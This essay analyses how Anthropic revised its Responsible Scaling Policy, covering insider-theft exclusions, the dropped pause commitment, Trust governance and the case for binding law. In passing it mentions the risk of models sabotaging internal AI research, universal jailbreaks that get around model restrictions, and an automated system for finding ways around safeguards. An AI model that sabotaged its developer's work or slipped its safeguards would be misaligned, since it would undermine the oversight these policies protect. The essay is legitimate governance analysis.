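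The change concerned insiders who might steal a model's weights. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. In version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to systems that process model weights. It excluded anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access, calling them "sophisticated" insiders regardless of their skill.

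If a criminal group bribed an engineer who works on these systems to copy the weights, the March standard would ordinarily have covered the threat, because the engineer was not working for a state. The May standard excluded it, which is awkward because Anthropic still had to guard against criminal groups, and they may well work through an employee or an employee's account. Greenblatt warned that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but it did not give a figure or explain which systems counted.

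Anthropic explained the change in the changelog. For weapons, its main worry at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's restrictions on almost any request, than through theft. For automated AI research, it worried mostly about models sabotaging work inside the company, which can happen without theft. Greenblatt found the weapons argument more persuasive than the research argument. He objected that a stolen model able to do a researcher's job could speed up the work of a hostile or less careful developer. The ASL-3 standard would also have to protect increasingly capable models until one reached a threshold that called for ASL-4 security.

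Lovely had good reason to consider this change more serious. The promise about ASL-4 concerned preparations for later models, while the security standard applied to Opus 4 immediately. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one, and that it might have been out of compliance before 14 May. He also gave innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. The policy documents do not show which explanation is right. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog, which stated what the standard excluded before and after.

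## Whether a promise the company can revise is worth relying on

Lovely cared less about what Anthropic changed in 2025 than about its freedom to change it. In Obsolete, he asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny", and used the ASL-4 episode to argue against letting AI companies regulate themselves. He did not set the argument out formally, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

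- Anthropic judges whether it is complying with its own policy, and a breach costs it nothing but reputation.
- Anthropic can change the policy through a process that it designed.
- Competition makes safety promises more expensive to keep as AI approaches human level.
- Voluntary promises therefore cannot stand in for law.

Nine months later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. TIME, not Lovely, broke that story, but the rewrite is still the best test of his argument because he made the argument before it happened.

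### Judging its own compliance

Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures. In October 2024, it published a list of lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, and one set was not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk.

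The new policy, released at the same time, relaxed two of the rules Anthropic had failed to follow. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. But Anthropic itself decided that its lapses were harmless and that the rules should be looser, which is the kind of arrangement Lovely objected to.

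On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a safety case. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold and the obligation from the policy. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the revised policy instead recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at a higher threshold.

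Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, said the company had been under enormous pressure to find that its models fell short of the higher thresholds, because declaring that a model had crossed one would force it to pause or slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. His solution was to remove the automatic pause, which would make it easier for the company to answer honestly. Lovely's complaint suggests a different solution, which is to have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

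Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. Each year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its safety judgments were right. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This improves on the situation Lovely described, but it is voluntary.

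The claim that a breach carries no penalty also needs updating, because California can now fine a developer under SB 53 for breaking its published safety framework. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise that appears only in the RSP may still have no legal force.

### Who approves a change

An Anthropic spokesperson disputed Lovely's suggestion that the company could update the policy at any time. The spokesperson wrote that Anthropic had "a defined process in place" and cited the rule that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

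Lovely answered by questioning the trust itself. In May 2024, TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the trust would choose three of the company's five directors by November of that year. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Lovely wrote that the trust "appears to have fallen short on a significant commitment", and Anthropic did not answer his question about it before he published. His caution was justified, because the list didn't show how many of the four directors the trust had chosen.

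Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. According to Fortune's report that month on the company's dual-class shares, the structure in the filing lets the trust elect a majority of the board and bars its trustees from directly holding company stock. The company's design therefore no longer has the gap that Lovely pointed to. The co-founders control just over half of the votes on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

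A majority of directors chosen by the trust could block a revision they thought reckless, but that protects the public only if those directors disagree with management. The most important revision so far was the 2026 rewrite, which Amodei and the board approved unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of the TIME story. The spokesperson was right that Anthropic cannot change the policy on a whim, but a careful process can still remove a promise entirely before the people relying on it need it.

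### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic revised it four times by July. The table compares the main provisions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Changes by version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or to match its rivals if all of them have strong safeguards | It would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
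| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do | No change |
| Protection of model weights from state-level theft | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry | No change |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required in this form | Every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |
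| Outside review of those reports | Not applicable | Required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information | The trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
| Staff who see the unredacted reports | Not applicable | All with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

The difference matters most in a close race. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could double the pace of AI progress before it can protect the weights from a hostile state, and a rival with weaker safeguards is weeks away from a similar model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was supposed to hold back. Under version 3.0, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. Anthropic could go ahead after explaining its reasons in a risk report. If it relied largely on the argument that rivals would pose the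 danger anyway, the report would have to cover what Anthropic had done to seek regulation, and both the board and the trust would have to approve it.

That gives the trust a veto in one of the cases where one is most needed. But the board still only has to consult the trust before changing the policy itself, so the directors could remove the veto without the trustees' consent.

The later revisions strengthened the policy by giving the trust a say over outside reviews, but weakened it by limiting who sees the full reports. Anthropic had counted on a large number of employees to notice if the public version left out something important. It explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July. These changes matter because the threshold determines which models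 count as "highly capable", and so when the commitments to delay and the required outside review apply.

The other main addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. It has met some of them. By April, it had launched research projects on unconventional ways to improve security. In October, nearly three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in its rewards program for outside testers. That is a demanding standard, though Anthropic made the comparison itself. These results suggest that a company can take a public goal seriously without binding itself to it. They are weaker evidence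 of what it would do if meeting a goal meant delaying a valuable product.

Lovely had asked Anthropic to flag important changes more clearly, and it did better with the rewrite than it had in 2025. Anthropic published an announcement and explained in the policy's introduction that it could no longer commit to the stricter measures on its own, but the announcement did not use the word "pause".

### Binding commitment or current best plan

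When Lovely shared his 2025 article on a forum, a reader asked whether Anthropic's original RSP was a binding commitment, which it would be wrong to break, or only the company's best plan at the time, which it could reasonably revise. Lovely answered that Anthropic had chosen the word "commit" and could have described the policy differently if it was unsure of keeping it. He added that a commitment a company can change isn't worth very much.

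Anthropic's wording supports him. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. But the policy had always contained an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception, which was in a footnote, made the main promise conditional on what rivals did.

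Some people say that Anthropic's staff described the policy very differently. After the 2026 rewrite, one critic recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. They had offered it as the firmer promise when he asked about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. Another critic said that people had chosen their careers partly because of the RSP.

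These are recollections of private conversations, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. However, he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also said he had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies. He hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on.

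Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression. They were unhappy about the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because they thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not honor. This is a sensible defense of the new policy, but if informed observers already doubted that Anthropic would keep its most important promise, that promise was worth much less than its wording suggested.

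### Whether competition wears promises down

Lovely's own evidence about competition was thin. A senior safety researcher at an unnamed AI company told him in February 2024 that voluntary governance works for a time, but that competitive pressure takes over as AI approaches human level. He also cited recent signs of haste at other companies. Google DeepMind had released its flagship model weeks before publishing its safety report, and the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days. These examples show companies cutting corners, but not necessarily because of competition.

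Anthropic provided better evidence when it explained the rewrite. It argued in version 3.0 that if careful developers paused while others raced ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Lovely's source had predicted something close to this, but Anthropic acted in advance, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

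Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, it had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to carry out some of the measures needed at higher levels, such as stopping the most capable state hackers.

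Karnofsky went further and argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do harm. Some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and without clear evidence of danger, the public would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He also thought a rigid promise could tie a company to burdensome measures that did very little to reduce risk. He did not rule out a pause if circumstances changed, but did not want Anthropic to commit to one beforehand.

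This is a reasonable argument against pausing in every case, but it doesn't solve a problem that Lovely had identified. A company's promise to hold back is most useful when holding back would hurt its business, because a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. If the company may drop the promise once rivals make it harmful to keep, outsiders can't count on it when they most need to.

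Anthropic's conduct since then is the best evidence that its promise is worth relying on. Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). In late November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

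So Anthropic did slow down under competition, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. The immediate cost may have been small, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. She also reported mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close to Anthropic, so outside pressure may have contributed. The pause is evidence against the claim that competition always keeps companies from slowing down, but it does not make the promise more reliable, because Anthropic still decides when to pause and when to resume.

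### From promises to law

By 2026, Anthropic largely agreed with Lovely's conclusion. It wrote in version 3.0 that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations was probably to have third parties oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments were good enough. Karnofsky also accepted that the matter could not be left to the companies.

Voluntary policies have also helped produce law. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and Williams and Freund say these served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lovely's argument is stronger against treating promises as a replacement for law than against using them to work out what a law should require.

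If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic has a strong reason to lobby for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought it had done less than this reasoning called for. The criticism grew after Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about slowing AI down, which were too new to have become legislative language. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and answered that a company which circulates a bill is showing what it will settle for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft not clearly better than no bill, because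 it would have overridden so much state law.

A month later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He still rejected stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that powerful AI could be built safely.

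Lovely now does not want companies to build AI that surpasses people, whereas Amodei wants the law to govern how they build it. In 2025, Lovely complained that the United States had no binding safeguards on frontier AI and asked companies to be more open about changes to their promises. His 2026 book calls for stopping the race to replace human labor, and he titled his September article in The Nation "Freeze AI!".

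The history of the RSP supports binding rules, but it doesn't show which of these remedies is right. Someone could accept everything Lovely says about voluntary promises and still prefer Amodei's speed limits, if they think developers can make the technology safe and its benefits justify the attempt. Both remedies also face the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise, because a country that slows down or stops alone may worry about its rivals just as a company does. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination with China.
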